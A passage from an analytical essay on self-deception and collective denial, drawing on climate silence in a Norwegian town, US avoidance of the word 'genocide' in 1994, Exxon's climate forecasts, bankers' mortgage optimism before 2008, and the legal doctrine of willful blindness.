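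The residents knew about climate change. One of them, Vigdis, was frightened when she sat down and thought about melting ice and floods, but the subject did not enter her everyday life. A teacher named Kjersti said, "We live in one way, and we think in another." In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Norgaard calls this a "double reality." She adapted the phrase from Robert Lifton, who described people carrying on as usual while knowing that a nuclear war could kill them at any moment.

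Norgaard explains the silence by unwritten rules about conversation, emotion and attention. People could remark on the strange weather, but raising its causes tended to end the conversation, and political meetings kept to local business. Adults were supposed to seem calm and in control, which left little room for fear or helplessness. Guilt was awkward too, because Norway's prosperity came largely from oil. Residents also learned from one another to think about nearby, manageable things.

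The study relies on one observer, already interested in the subject, who spent one winter in one town. It has no comparison town where people talked freely about the climate, so it cannot show that these rules caused the inaction. A single warm winter is weak evidence of a global trend, and a resident who shrugged at the newspaper stories might have been reasoning quite well. The interviews are better evidence that people found the subject painful and chose to avoid it.

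### Denying a fact, its meaning or its demands

The sociologist Stanley Cohen grew up in South Africa under apartheid and wondered why other white people did not seem to see what he saw. He later lived in Israel, where he helped investigate the torture of Palestinian detainees. Some people said that nothing had happened, others that something had happened but it was not torture, and others that it was justified. Cohen's *States of Denial* (2001) distinguishes three kinds of denial by what a person denies.

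| Kind of denial | What the person denies | About a massacre | About the climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | The fact | "Nothing happened here." | "The planet is not warming." |
| Interpretive | Its usual meaning | "These people died in a war." | "The warming is natural." |
| Implicatory | What it requires one to do | "It is terrible, but it is not our job to stop it." | "It is serious, but I have other things to think about." |

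Bygdaby's residents mostly fit the last row. They accepted the fact and its meaning but did not let either affect what they did.

The scheme sorts statements by content, and Cohen notes that any of them may be true, a lie, or something in between, where the speaker half knows the truth. He thinks that governments' denials are mostly calculated, and that half-knowing denial is more important for understanding the public.

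In *The Elephant in the Room*, Eviatar Zerubavel (2006) explains how people maintain a silence together. Suppose two neighbors both worry about the climate. When one doesn't mention it, the other takes this as a sign that the subject is out of place and stays silent too, which confirms the first neighbor's impression that it is. Politeness also helps maintain the silence, because people learn from childhood to overlook things that would embarrass others. Anyone who speaks up embarrasses the whole group, and Zerubavel observes that other members often denounce that person as a traitor.

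At Nokia, employees kept quiet because their superiors could punish them. In Bygdaby nobody had that power, and an awkward pause was enough.

### The word "genocide" in 1994

Over about 100 days beginning in April 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed some 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The United States sent no troops to stop them and pressed the United Nations to withdraw its peacekeepers. American officials avoided calling the killing genocide for weeks.

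Few of them denied that people were dying. In the first three weeks, senior officials described the deaths as casualties of a civil war, which is interpretive denial in Cohen's terms. In *Bystanders to Genocide* (2001), the journalist Samantha Power writes that they insist they really saw it that way. This view was not absurd at first, because Rwanda's government had been fighting Tutsi-led rebels since 1990. Harvard Magazine's *An End to Evasion* (2002) points out that the killing looked to outsiders as if that war had resumed.

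The excuse did not last long. American diplomats reported within three days that extremists meant to eliminate the Tutsi. On April 19, Human Rights Watch estimated that 100,000 people were dead and called it genocide. A military intelligence report of May 9 distinguished the army's organized killing of civilians from its war with the rebels, and called the killing of civilians "genocide." The report is among the documents that Ferroggiaro (2001) edited for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

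The same collection shows how carefully officials chose their words. A Pentagon paper of May 1 warned that a finding of genocide could commit the government to "do something." On May 16, a State Department lawyer concluded that there was little question that genocidal acts had occurred. On May 21, Secretary of State Warren Christopher allowed diplomats to say that "acts of genocide" had occurred, but he permitted only limited use of "genocide" by itself, at one UN meeting. When a reporter asked in June how many acts of genocide make a genocide, the department's spokeswoman said she was not in a position to answer. Later that day, Christopher relented on using the word.

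Fear of a legal duty to intervene might explain why officials avoided the word "genocide" at the beginning of May, but it cannot explain why they still avoided it after May 21. The memo that Christopher approved that day found that using the word would create no such duty. Five days later a White House lawyer agreed, adding that using it would "increase political pressure to do something," according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Clinton Aides Weighed Fallout Of Calling Rwanda Killing 'Genocide'* (2014). Officials kept avoiding the word for another two weeks. In 2004 the State Department's legal adviser again found that a genocide finding, this time about Darfur in Sudan, would have no immediate legal consequences, as Links' *Rwanda/Darfur* (2011) reports. Secretary of State Colin Powell then used the word in public and said that it required no new action.

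The wording of late May and June 1994 was therefore calculated. The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing* goes further and argues that the government deliberately preserved its ability to deny that it knew. Ferroggiaro (2004), in *The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*, concludes that the decision not to intervene did not come from a lack of information. People who deliberately avoid a word they think is accurate are not deceiving themselves about the facts.

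Officials' belief that they could do nothing useful is a more plausible case of self-deception. Power found that most officials who opposed getting involved were firmly convinced they were doing all they could. Richard Clarke, who handled peacekeeping at the White House, remembered the remaining UN force as incapable of helping anyone. Yet around April 21 the deputy secretary was told in a State Department memo that this force was protecting 12,000 refugees in the capital. Pentagon officials argued that the airport was unsafe, though UN flights had been landing there, according to their own weekly report in mid-May.

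These officials had a strong motive to believe that a small force could do nothing. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia the previous October, and nobody wanted to repeat that. If a small force could not help, leaving was regrettable but not their fault. Their judgment may also have been honest, since the mission was very dangerous and ten Belgian peacekeepers had been murdered on the first day. But they apparently did not test it. Power reports that they never debated American military intervention, and that President Bill Clinton never called his senior advisers together to discuss the killings.

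Some of the silence was not calculated. *Rwanda's Genocide* (Power, 2004) describes a State Department briefing at which an official spoke about Rwanda. The spokesman who followed her praised the film *Schindler's List* for showing that one person can make a difference during a genocide. Nobody in the room, including the journalists, connected his remark to Rwanda.

### What people think their neighbors think

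Zerubavel's account suggests that many people privately care about a subject that nobody mentions. Researchers can check this with surveys that ask people what they think and what they believe others think.

Psychologists have studied pluralistic ignorance, the gap between what people privately think and what they believe others think, since the early twentieth century. For example, a teacher gives a lecture that confuses the whole class, then asks for questions, but no one raises a hand. Each student keeps quiet to avoid looking foolish, but wrongly takes the others' silence to mean that they understood.

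The economist Peter Andre and colleagues, whose 2024 results Our World in Data summarizes, looked for this pattern in attitudes to climate change. They added questions to the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, which reached nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that 43 of 100 other people in their country would say the same, and the average guess was too low in every country. Eighty-nine percent wanted their government to do more about global warming.

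People may have said yes to please the interviewer. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that researchers test for this by comparing survey answers with behavior such as donations. In an American sample, those who said yes gave 43 percent more to a climate charity than the others. This suggests that the answers are related to behavior, but it does not show that 69 percent would pay. If about three in eight of those who said yes would not pay, the true share would be 43 percent, as the public guessed.

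Another possible explanation is that people who have no idea tend to guess near the middle. That would pull guesses down from 69 toward 50, but not below 50. The average guess was 43, which suggests that people are pessimistic about one another.

People also underestimate public support for climate action when the question doesn't involve giving money. In 2022, Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber found that 66 to 80 percent of Americans supported various major climate policies, but Americans estimated that only 37 to 43 percent did. People who work on the problem underestimate support too. In 2025, Ximeng Fang, Joshua Ettinger and Stefania Innocenti reported that people attending the UN Environment Assembly guessed that 37 percent of the world's population would give the 1 percent.

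Correcting the mistake ought to help if people hold back because they think they are alone. In the global survey, a person whose guess about others was one percentage point higher was 0.46 points more likely to be willing to pay. If higher guesses caused the willingness, closing the whole gap of 26 points would raise it by

0.46 × 26 ≈ 12 percentage points.

But causation may run the other way, since people who are willing to pay may assume that others are too. Only an experiment can distinguish the two explanations.

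In a 2016 experiment by Geiger and Janet Swim, concerned people who learned that others shared their concern became more willing to discuss climate change, largely because they no longer expected to seem incompetent. Andre and colleagues told Americans how many others try to fight global warming, or think people should, and this raised donations and support for climate policies, most of all among skeptics. A larger trial, by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues in 2024, had more modest results. It tested eleven short interventions, including a message about how widespread concern is, on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. None made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Correcting people's beliefs about how many others are concerned may be more likely to get them to talk than to make an effort.

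Pluralistic ignorance can therefore keep a town silent when people are wrong only about their neighbors' views, not about the climate. That mistake need not come from self-deception. Newspapers give space to a vocal minority of skeptics, and slow progress looks like a lack of support. Motive may also play a part, because believing that nobody else would pay is convenient for someone who does not want to. The surveys do not measure how much of the gap comes from that motive.

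### Exxon's forecasts

The oil company Exxon spoke publicly about climate change and had ample information about it. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), collected every global warming forecast they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, which predicted an average warming of 0.20°C per decade. Ten of the 16 (63 percent) matched later temperatures, or 10 of 12 (83 percent) if one counts each graph or table only once.

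Exxon's warming forecasts agreed, on average, with those of university and government scientists at the time. This agreement is a fairer test of what Exxon knew than whether the forecasts came true, which nobody could have known in 1982. Exxon's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. That year, chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming.

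This is much closer to deceiving others than the silence in Bygdaby is. Exxon's scientists were accurate, but that does not prove that the chief executive believed them. Raymond may have preferred the skeptics he quoted, and an oil executive had obvious reasons to find them convincing. If so, he deceived himself, and the company's public statements were sincere but badly biased. Exxon also did not hide all of its research, since its scientists published some of these forecasts in journals.

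A company's spending is better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are. In 2015 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Mobil, which later merged with Exxon, had allowed for rising seas when designing gas facilities in Nova Scotia in 1996. In 1997, Mobil ran an advertisement calling climate science too uncertain to justify a costly plan of action. Even if its engineers were only allowing for something that might never happen, Mobil was willing to pay to protect its own property from an uncertain danger, but not when action would reduce its sales.

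Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check their choice of quotations, but it matters less for the forecasts, which others can compare with the temperature record.

### When "denial" is only a label

Calling someone "in denial" can be a way to avoid arguing with them. If the term covers both people who dispute the danger and people who accept it but do nothing, almost the only way to escape the charge is to agree with the accuser and join the campaign. Cohen's scheme is open to this problem because he describes the opposite of denial as responding appropriately to what one knows. Anyone who applies the term has therefore already decided what response is appropriate.

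Cohen admits that "denial" is a very ambiguous word, but he never found a better one. He adds that, strictly speaking, people can deny only what they know. By that standard, an honest skeptic who has looked at the evidence and finds it weak is not in denial. She may be wrong, or even self-deceived, but her conclusion alone doesn't show it.

The rule does not protect someone who accepts the evidence and feels powerless. A student in Bygdaby told Norgaard that many people think, "I can't do anything about it anyway." This is practically true for a single resident, since Norway produces about a tenth of a percent of the world's greenhouse gases and the town produces a tiny part of that. Cohen accepts that such statements can be fully justified, citing the example of someone far away who can do nothing about death squads in Colombia.

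Norgaard's defenders can reply that although powerlessness explains why people did not act, it does not explain why they avoided talking about climate change. People discuss wars, football and the weather without being able to influence them. Her interviews suggest that fear and guilt made climate change uncomfortable to discuss. The belief that "I can't do anything" is also partly self-fulfilling, since voters acting together can change the policy of a major oil exporter.

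This reply supports a charge of avoidance, which is weaker than a charge of self-deception. Harding (2015), reviewing the book in *Living in Denial*, observes that the residents had no interest in deceiving others but many motives for deceiving themselves. But self-deception also requires a false belief, and it is hard to identify one that most of them held. They read the newspaper stories without disputing them or holding them to an unfair standard, and then thought about something else. The best candidates for self-deception are residents who told themselves that Norway was too small to matter, although it was one of the world's largest oil exporters.

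### Whether a society can deceive itself

A society has no procedure for settling what it thinks about the climate, whereas a company has a board and even NASA's scattered managers followed a procedure for deciding to launch. Most accounts of how a group's beliefs can differ from its members' therefore do not apply here. Nobody combines the members' judgments by a vote, and no operative members decide on everyone's behalf. Joint acceptance does not apply either, because people have to express it openly, and here they say nothing.

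The remaining account is the summative one, on which a society is self-deceived if most of its members are. On this account, the surveys are evidence against the claim that society is self-deceived, at least about the danger itself, because large majorities say they want more done about it.

Even so, the silence is more than a set of private habits, because each person's avoidance depends on the cooperation of others. A resident of Bygdaby who moved to a town full of climate campaigners would find it much harder to keep avoiding the subject. Norgaard calls this "socially organized denial," which describes the causes well. It is less clear what the town itself believes. One might infer from its habits that it believes the climate does not matter, as one might infer that a university that underpays women has a low opinion of their work, but the town's habits fit other explanations equally well,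 including the belief that the climate matters and nobody there can help. Without a decision that depends on which belief the town holds, there is little reason to prefer either explanation.

Governments do make such decisions, which bind the whole country, and public silence can mislead them. A minister who hears few people mention the climate may conclude that voters would reject a fuel tax, and drop it. She is misinformed if she has seen no polls. But if she dismisses polls showing support as empty talk, while accepting an equally rough poll in favor of a tax cut, she is probably deceiving herself.

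## Banks and mortgage risk before the 2008 crisis

Mobil's spending on its gas facilities was better evidence of its beliefs about the climate than its advertisements were. Economists have applied a similar test to the bankers who turned risky home loans into securities before the 2008 financial crisis, by looking up the houses they bought for themselves. American house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30 percent, according to an index of 20 large metropolitan areas. The losses on mortgages led to the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. A government commission wrote in 2011 that alarm bells had been "clanging inside financial institutions." Bankers who recognized the danger and carried on were gambling or cheating, while the others may have deceived themselves or simply been wrong.

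### How risky loans became safe-looking bonds

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans, often a few thousand of them. The bank that assembles the pool divides the claims into slices. When borrowers default, the lowest slices absorb the losses first, and the top slice loses money only when the others are gone. If the lower slices make up 20 percent of the pool and lenders recover half of each bad loan by selling the house, 40 percent of the borrowers can lose their homes before the top slice loses money. Rating agencies therefore gave top slices their best grade, AAA, even when the loans were subprime, or made to borrowers with poor credit records. Banks also combined about a hundred low slices from different pools into a new security, a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and sliced it in the same way.

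The CDO was safe only if the low slices of mortgage pools it held did not all fail together, but they did when house prices fell nationwide. Foote, Gerardi and Willen report in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that investors lost money on fewer than 10 percent of the AAA slices of mortgage pools from 2006, but on about 90 percent of the AAA slices of that year's mortgage CDOs. Banks had kept many of those CDO slices.

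### What the bankers did with their own money

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) compared 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the securitization industry's 2006 conference in Las Vegas with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. Public records showed when each person had bought and sold homes. A house is a large part of most people's wealth, and nobody earns a bonus by buying one, so the purchases reveal what people thought about house prices when their own money was at risk.

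Cheng and colleagues concentrated on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes, because people often buy a first home for reasons such as marriage or children, whatever they think of the market. In 2005, close to the peak, securitization managers made about 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for stock analysts and 8 for lawyers. The managers were also slower than the stock analysts to sell homes from 2004 to 2006. All three groups would have done better from 2000 to 2010 by keeping the homes they started with, but the managers' trades cost them about 2.7 percentage points more than the stock analysts' trades did. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did worse than those at firms that invested in them, although the issuers might be expected to have known more.

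This is good evidence that the typical manager did not see a general crash coming, but weaker evidence of self-deception, because the managers had other reasons to buy. The average income of managers who bought homes was 37 percent higher in the boom than in the years before it, compared with a 16 percent rise for stock analysts who bought. Cheng and colleagues answer that managers who expected their bonuses to disappear would have bought cheaper houses relative to their income, and the managers in the study did not. But the managers were already buying more than the stock analysts in 2002, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for owning property. Adjusted for age and ownership of several homes, the gap with the lawyers in 2005 was too small to rule out chance.

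The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so one of them could have thought that the loans he packaged were terrible but that a home on his own street was a good investment. The researchers could not see whether anyone had bet against housing in some other way, although doing so was difficult and expensive.

In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues used real estate lawyers as a comparison group and found that the lawyers had done better with their homes than the managers had. This result would be useful because the lawyers knew property well but did not make mortgage securities. But the published version uses other lawyers, so the draft's result deserves only a little weight.

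### Lehman's five scenarios

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that went bankrupt three years later, estimated the losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five scenarios for house prices. Foote and colleagues consider the analysts' report crucial to understanding why investors bought such loans.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Losses on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
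| Three favorable scenarios | Rise by roughly 5 to 11 percent a year | 80% | 1–6% |
| "Pessimistic" | Stay flat for three years | 15% | 11.1% |
| "Meltdown" | Fall by 5 percent a year for three years | 5% | 17.1% |

Prices then fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 forecasters expected losses of about 22 percent on loans of this kind. The analysts had therefore understood quite well how falling prices would affect such loans, but they thought prices were very unlikely to fall.

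One crash does not prove that 5 percent was the wrong number, since unlikely things happen. But a 5 percent chance of disaster is large for a bank that invests mostly borrowed money. Even if every favorable scenario meant a loss of 6 percent, the average loss over all five would be

0.80 × 6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 ≈ 7.3 percent,

and the meltdown contributes less than one point of that. An investor who looked at the average would hardly notice the meltdown, but a bank needs to survive it only once to find out that the average was no help.

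Other forecasters reached the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. The rating agency Standard & Poor's studied a scenario in which house prices fell by 30 percent on the coasts and 10 percent inland, and expected lifetime losses of only 5.8 percent. Analysts at one bank replied that their own figure for the same scenario was more than twice as high. Both still liked subprime securities, the agency because it thought a fall in prices would do little harm, and the analysts because they thought prices would not fall much. Since they disagreed about the reasons but agreed on the profitable conclusion, one may suspect that they settled on the conclusion first.

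The optimism also continued after the boom ended. From December 2006 to March 2007, one large bank's monthly updates on house prices reported "early stabilization signs," then stronger signs, then "tentative" stabilization, and then "continued" stabilization. In September 2007 the bank described prices as "near the bottom." Its November update began with the word "UGLY!", and by May 2008 the bank expected prices to drop another 15 percent.

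### Warnings at Citigroup and UBS

Richard Bowen was a chief underwriter in Citigroup's consumer lending group, whose staff checked whether loans met the bank's standards. In mid-2006 he discovered that more than 60 percent of the mortgages his group bought and resold fell short of those standards or lacked required documents. In 2007 the share passed 80 percent, according to The American Prospect. A Reuters story carried by EdgeProp describes most of them as prime mortgages, made to borrowers with good credit. Citigroup sold them to investors, including the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

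CBS News reported that Bowen sent his managers weekly messages about these problems. On November 3, 2007, he emailed four senior figures at the bank, including former Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin. Bowen (2010) told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* that he had warned of "significant but possibly unrecognized financial losses" and asked for an investigation by people from outside his division. House prices had been falling for about a year by then, so the email came too late to prevent much, and his 2006 warnings matter more.

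Some of the people above Bowen seem to have known that they were buying bad loans. According to New Economic Perspectives' *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015), he told the commission's staff that Citigroup had decided to "hold our nose" and buy mortgages on which borrowers merely stated their income, because it wanted to stay in business. Columbia Journalism Review reported that an executive on the Wall Street side of the bank also overturned decisions by Bowen's underwriters to reject loans. After Bowen's warnings, the bank reassigned him.

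The top executives may instead have been misinformed. Bowen wrote in his email that Citigroup's chief audit and finance executives had not heard about the breakdowns or had not recognized them. What a bank legally knows when its employees know different things is a separate question. Bowen's account also comes from one man with a grievance, and other Citigroup executives blamed the bank's losses on unexpected economic events. But the defects he counted were in the loan files, where others could check them.

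The Swiss bank UBS lost $45 billion after ignoring its own analyst's warnings about the mortgage market. The analyst, Tom Zimmerman, began raising alarms about mortgage credit in 2005, as a former colleague recalls in stories.finance's *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally*. That fall he gave a presentation with a subtitle to the effect that subprime securities were almost all about home prices. In February 2007 he published the names of six bonds he expected to default.

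### Bénabou's model of contagious denial

The economist Roland Bénabou's 2013 paper *Groupthink* proposes an explanation for why a banker who wanted to believe in house prices would become more optimistic when his colleagues were optimistic. The title is Janis's word for a group's misplaced agreement. Bénabou's explanation requires neither imitation nor pressure. Everyone in his model sees the same news, so nobody can learn anything by watching the others.

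The members of a group decide whether to put effort into a joint project. Each member's payoff is

θ[αe + (1 − α)ē],

where e is the member's own effort (1 or 0), ē is the average effort of the others and θ is the value of the project. The number α is the weight of one's own effort in one's payoff, so a low α means that members depend heavily on one another. Effort also costs c. A good project has the value θ_H and a bad one has the value θ_L. If θ_L is negative, working on a bad project does damage, as buying more subprime loans did in 2006.

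People also enjoy or dread what they expect. Someone who expects a payoff of 10 gets pleasure worth 10 times s while waiting, and someone who expects a loss suffers in proportion. When bad news arrives, each member can accept it and stop working, or take on a burden m, such as the strain of explaining the news away, and carry on.

This example uses illustrative numbers and a simplified model that omits discounting of the future and assumes that people in denial fully believe the project is good. Let s = 0.5, θ_H = 4, θ_L = −2, c = 0.5, m = 1.2 and α = 0.3, and suppose the news is bad.

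If everyone else faces the news, none of them work on the project, and a realist gets 0. A lone denier expects 4, and the pleasure of expecting it adds 2 to his payoff. But his effort subtracts 0.5, his denial 1.2, and his loss on the project 0.6. His total is −0.3, so he does better to face the news too.

If everyone else is in denial, a realist loses 1.4 from their efforts and another 0.7 from dreading that loss, for a total of −2.1. A denier still enjoys 2 but loses 1.7, then another 2 on the project, for a total of −1.7.

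| | Others face the news | Others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Total for a realist | 0 | −2.1 |
| Total for a denier | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Gain from denial | −0.3 | +0.4 |

In this simplified case, the gain from denial is

sθ_H − c − m + αθ_L − s(1 − α)θ_L·a,

where a is 1 if the others deny the news and 0 if they do not. Only the last term depends on other people. It is worth 0.7 here, which is the dread that their mistakes cause a realist and that a denier avoids. Facing facts hurts more when other people are busy making the facts worse.

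Either realism or denial can therefore sustain itself in the same group. Everyone would be better off if all were realists, but in a group of deniers nobody gains by being the only realist. If people depended less on one another, with α = 0.9, the gain from denial would be −1.5 or −1.4, so nobody would choose it whatever the others did. If θ_L were positive, other people's denial would do some good and make the bad news easier to accept. Bénabou calls this group morale and gives the example of a sports team.

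The same thing can happen in a market through prices. Investors who ignore bad news keep buying or building, which makes the eventual crash worse. The prospect of a worse crash gives each investor a reason to stop buying, but it also increases the loss he would have to admit on what he already owns. If he owns a lot, he may keep buying to avoid admitting that loss. This requires assets that are hard to sell, and many banks had plenty of them. Only 18 percent of the assets that the investment bank Bear Stearns reported in mid-2007 traded in active markets with readily available prices.

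Nobody has measured s or m in a bank, and a single case can't easily refute a model that allows both realism and denial. The model's psychological assumption has better support. Bénabou cites a 2011 experiment by Guy Mayraz in which people played buyers or sellers who would trade at a future price. Their predictions leaned toward the price that would profit them, even though they earned money for accuracy.

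### Leaders, subordinates and dissenters

Bénabou also applies the model to a manager and a worker. The worker may lose his job if the manager ignores bad news and invests too much, but the manager loses very little if the worker ignores it and works too hard. Because the manager's denial gives workers much more to dread, they tend to follow their managers into realism or denial, while managers seldom follow their workers. Workers in this model sincerely come to share the manager's view even if they fear no one, whereas subordinates at Nokia hid what they knew because they feared their superiors.

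Bowen did not join in the denial. The model allows for people like him, who care less about pleasant expectations or whose jobs reward them differently, but it also explains why they are unwelcome. Once the others have denied the bad news and invested, a dissenter cannot get their money back and can only spoil their hopes. They refuse to listen, and may even go to further trouble to forget the warning. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed. Knowing that any dissenter will be ignored also makes it easier for people to deny bad news in the first place.

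Before any news arrives, however, the same people would prefer to belong to a group that faces facts. They therefore have a reason to protect dissent in advance, through rules for whistleblowers, devil's advocates or a free press. To continue the illustration, suppose such a rule gives a dissenter a chance p of making the bad news impossible to ignore after everyone has invested. A denier who hears her loses a pleasure worth 2 and acquires a dread worth −1. The gain from joining the others in denial then falls from 0.4 to

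0.4 − 3p,

which is negative once p exceeds about 0.13. A dissenter with a one-in-seven chance of getting through would be enough to prevent collective denial in this group, though nobody would thank her at the time.

In Bénabou's model, protected dissent works mainly by making denial less attractive in advance. The experiments on devil's advocates did not test this effect, because they measured whether dissent improves a discussion already under way. For the effect to occur, the dissenter must have a real chance of being heard, and Bowen apparently did not have one, despite his weekly messages.

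### Bonuses, fraud and reasonable error

Before the 2008 crisis, insiders mostly held on to bad mortgage assets and had their own money in them. Many people explain the crisis without self-deception, and on one account bankers understood the risks but took them because their bonuses came early and the losses would fall on shareholders or on taxpayers who bailed out the banks. This account predicts that insiders would have passed the bad assets on and kept their own money out of them. Foote and colleagues point out that six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that had made such loans. Executives at Bear Stearns had invested in its two mortgage funds that ran into trouble in 2007, and its employees held 30 percent of its stock until the last day. The biggest winner was the hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages before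 and made $15 billion by betting against them.

Bonuses still help explain why banks took on mortgage risk. A trader keeps his bonus from 2005 even if his shares are worthless in 2008, so large losses do not prove that he believed the investments were safe. The hope of a bailout might explain why banks kept the top slices of CDOs, which would lose money only in a disaster. But neither motive explains why managers who expected a crash would buy second homes just before it. It seems more likely that pay influenced people partly by shaping what they believed, since those who earn their living from rising house prices have little reason to question whether the rise will last.

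Another explanation is fraud, which would mean that insiders knew the loans were worse than the documents showed and investors did not. Bowen's figures are strong evidence that this happened at Citigroup. Foote and colleagues answer that lenders disclosed their lax checks by giving each loan a code that showed investors whether anyone had verified the borrower's income. That answer is incomplete, because a code for "stated income" does not show whether the stated income is true.

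The Lehman report is better evidence that fraud was not the main cause. Its analysts predicted losses of 17 percent if house prices fell slightly less than they did, and actual losses were about 22 percent. If hidden defects had caused most of the losses, a forecast based on the disclosed data should have been much less accurate. This argument is also limited, because earlier loans involved some fraud too, and the analysts' estimates would have unknowingly included its effects.

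The last rival explanation is reasonable error, which predicts that careful people with nothing at stake would have made the same mistake. Economists did disagree about house prices in 2005. Average national prices, not adjusted for inflation, had not fallen over a full year since at least the early 1970s, and most data on subprime loans began around 1998. Foote and colleagues favor a similar explanation. They think that borrowers and lenders acted sensibly given their optimism about prices, and that economists cannot yet explain the source of such optimism, in this case or in the Dutch tulip craze of the 1630s. Paulson's success does little to refute them, because some investors always bet against a boom and only those who win become famous.

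But the banks had the means to do better. Löffler (2008) applied standard statistical models to house prices and found that forecasts from 2005 or earlier would have produced stress scenarios worse than the actual fall, at probabilities that banks say they consider when they manage risk. He concluded that risk managers had either not used their tools or been overruled by their superiors. Data on falling markets also existed, since house prices in Massachusetts had dropped by more than 20 percent between 1988 and 1992. This evidence gave banks good reason to prepare for a crash, though it does not show that one was likely in 2005. Lehman's managers should have seen the same need to prepare from the bank's 5 percent estimate.

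### How far the bankers deceived themselves

The banks' own analysts had written down the evidence about house prices, so it was easy to find. They had worked out how much a fall in prices would cost and even disagreed in print about the figures. The evidence about Citigroup's loans reached fewer people. Bowen reported it to his managers and, late in 2007, to the bank's leadership.

Believing that house prices would keep rising protected the bankers' bonuses, their jobs and the value of what they already owned. They also had some real evidence for this belief. Lenders had loosened their standards gradually, and each new round of loans did well while prices rose, much as space shuttles had returned safely with damaged O-rings before the Challenger disaster.

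The monthly updates show the clearest double standard, reporting signs of recovery in one decline after another. An analyst with no preference would sometimes have also made the opposite error, mistaking a good month for the start of a fall. An early opinion could explain this stubbornness without any motive, as in the hidden-profile experiments. House purchases help separate the two explanations, because stock analysts and lawyers had lived through the same boom and read the same newspapers but had less at stake in mortgages. The securitization managers bought more houses than either group in 2005. Their stake is a likely reason, though higher pay and optimistic colleagues may account for some of the difference.

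Most of these managers probably believed that house prices were safe. Many of them fit the summative account of self-deception, and Bénabou's model is one explanation of why they made the same mistake together. The Citigroup executives who disliked the loans but bought them anyway fit the account much less well. Buying the loans was a gamble, and selling them to others as sound was close to lying. Optimism about house prices would have made both easier, because a banker who is sure that a house will always be worth more than the debt on it can tell himself that a false income on the application will never matter.

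## Willful blindness in the law of persons and companies

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, also called willful ignorance, courts treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a suspected fact as if he knew it. Many crimes require knowledge, so without such a rule people could escape conviction by taking care not to find out. The law is harder on a banker who never asked whether the incomes on his mortgages were true because he was afraid of the answer than on one who never asked because he was sure it would not matter. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, cites the federal judge Jed Rakoff, who argued that prosecutors could have used the doctrine against executives after the 2008 financial crisis.

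### A driver who stopped looking

Charles Jewell and a friend met a stranger named Ray in a bar in Tijuana, Mexico. They testified that Ray offered to sell them marijuana and, when they declined, offered them $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it didn't sound right, but Jewell agreed. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat.

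Jewell told an agent he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed the officers at the border wouldn't find anything either. At his trial he said he had noticed an empty space in the trunk but not investigated it. The judge told the jury it could convict him even if he did not know about the drugs, provided his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth."

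In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Jewell's conviction. The majority held that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are not quite certain of. It also worried that many drug couriers could truthfully say they had never known what they were carrying.

Four judges dissented. Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that the jury should have heard two further conditions: that Jewell thought it highly probable that the car contained drugs, and that he did not actually believe it contained none. Kennedy gave the example of a child who brings home a gift-wrapped package from his mother, and who may purposely avoid learning what is in it but is still innocent.

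Kennedy took both conditions from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence," unless he actually believes otherwise. Simons (2022) points out that the Code does not require deliberate avoidance. Sarch thinks its wording is both too broad and too narrow. The Code may count a traveler as knowing that his suitcase contains drugs if he thinks it probably does but has no way to check, even though he has not avoided anything. It does not cover a traveler who puts the chance at 30 or 40 percent and carefully avoids looking, even though he is willfully ignorant.

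### A copied fryer

The Supreme Court set out its own test for willful blindness in a patent lawsuit, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). The French company SEB had invented a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him what it had copied. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to an American company that undercut SEB.

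SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing others to infringe its patent, which the Court held requires knowledge. Nothing showed directly that Pentalpha knew of the patent before its customer told it of SEB's first lawsuit. The Court ruled against it anyway, because a defendant is willfully blind if he

1. believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

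Pentalpha's president held American patents and knew that products made for other markets usually lack US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

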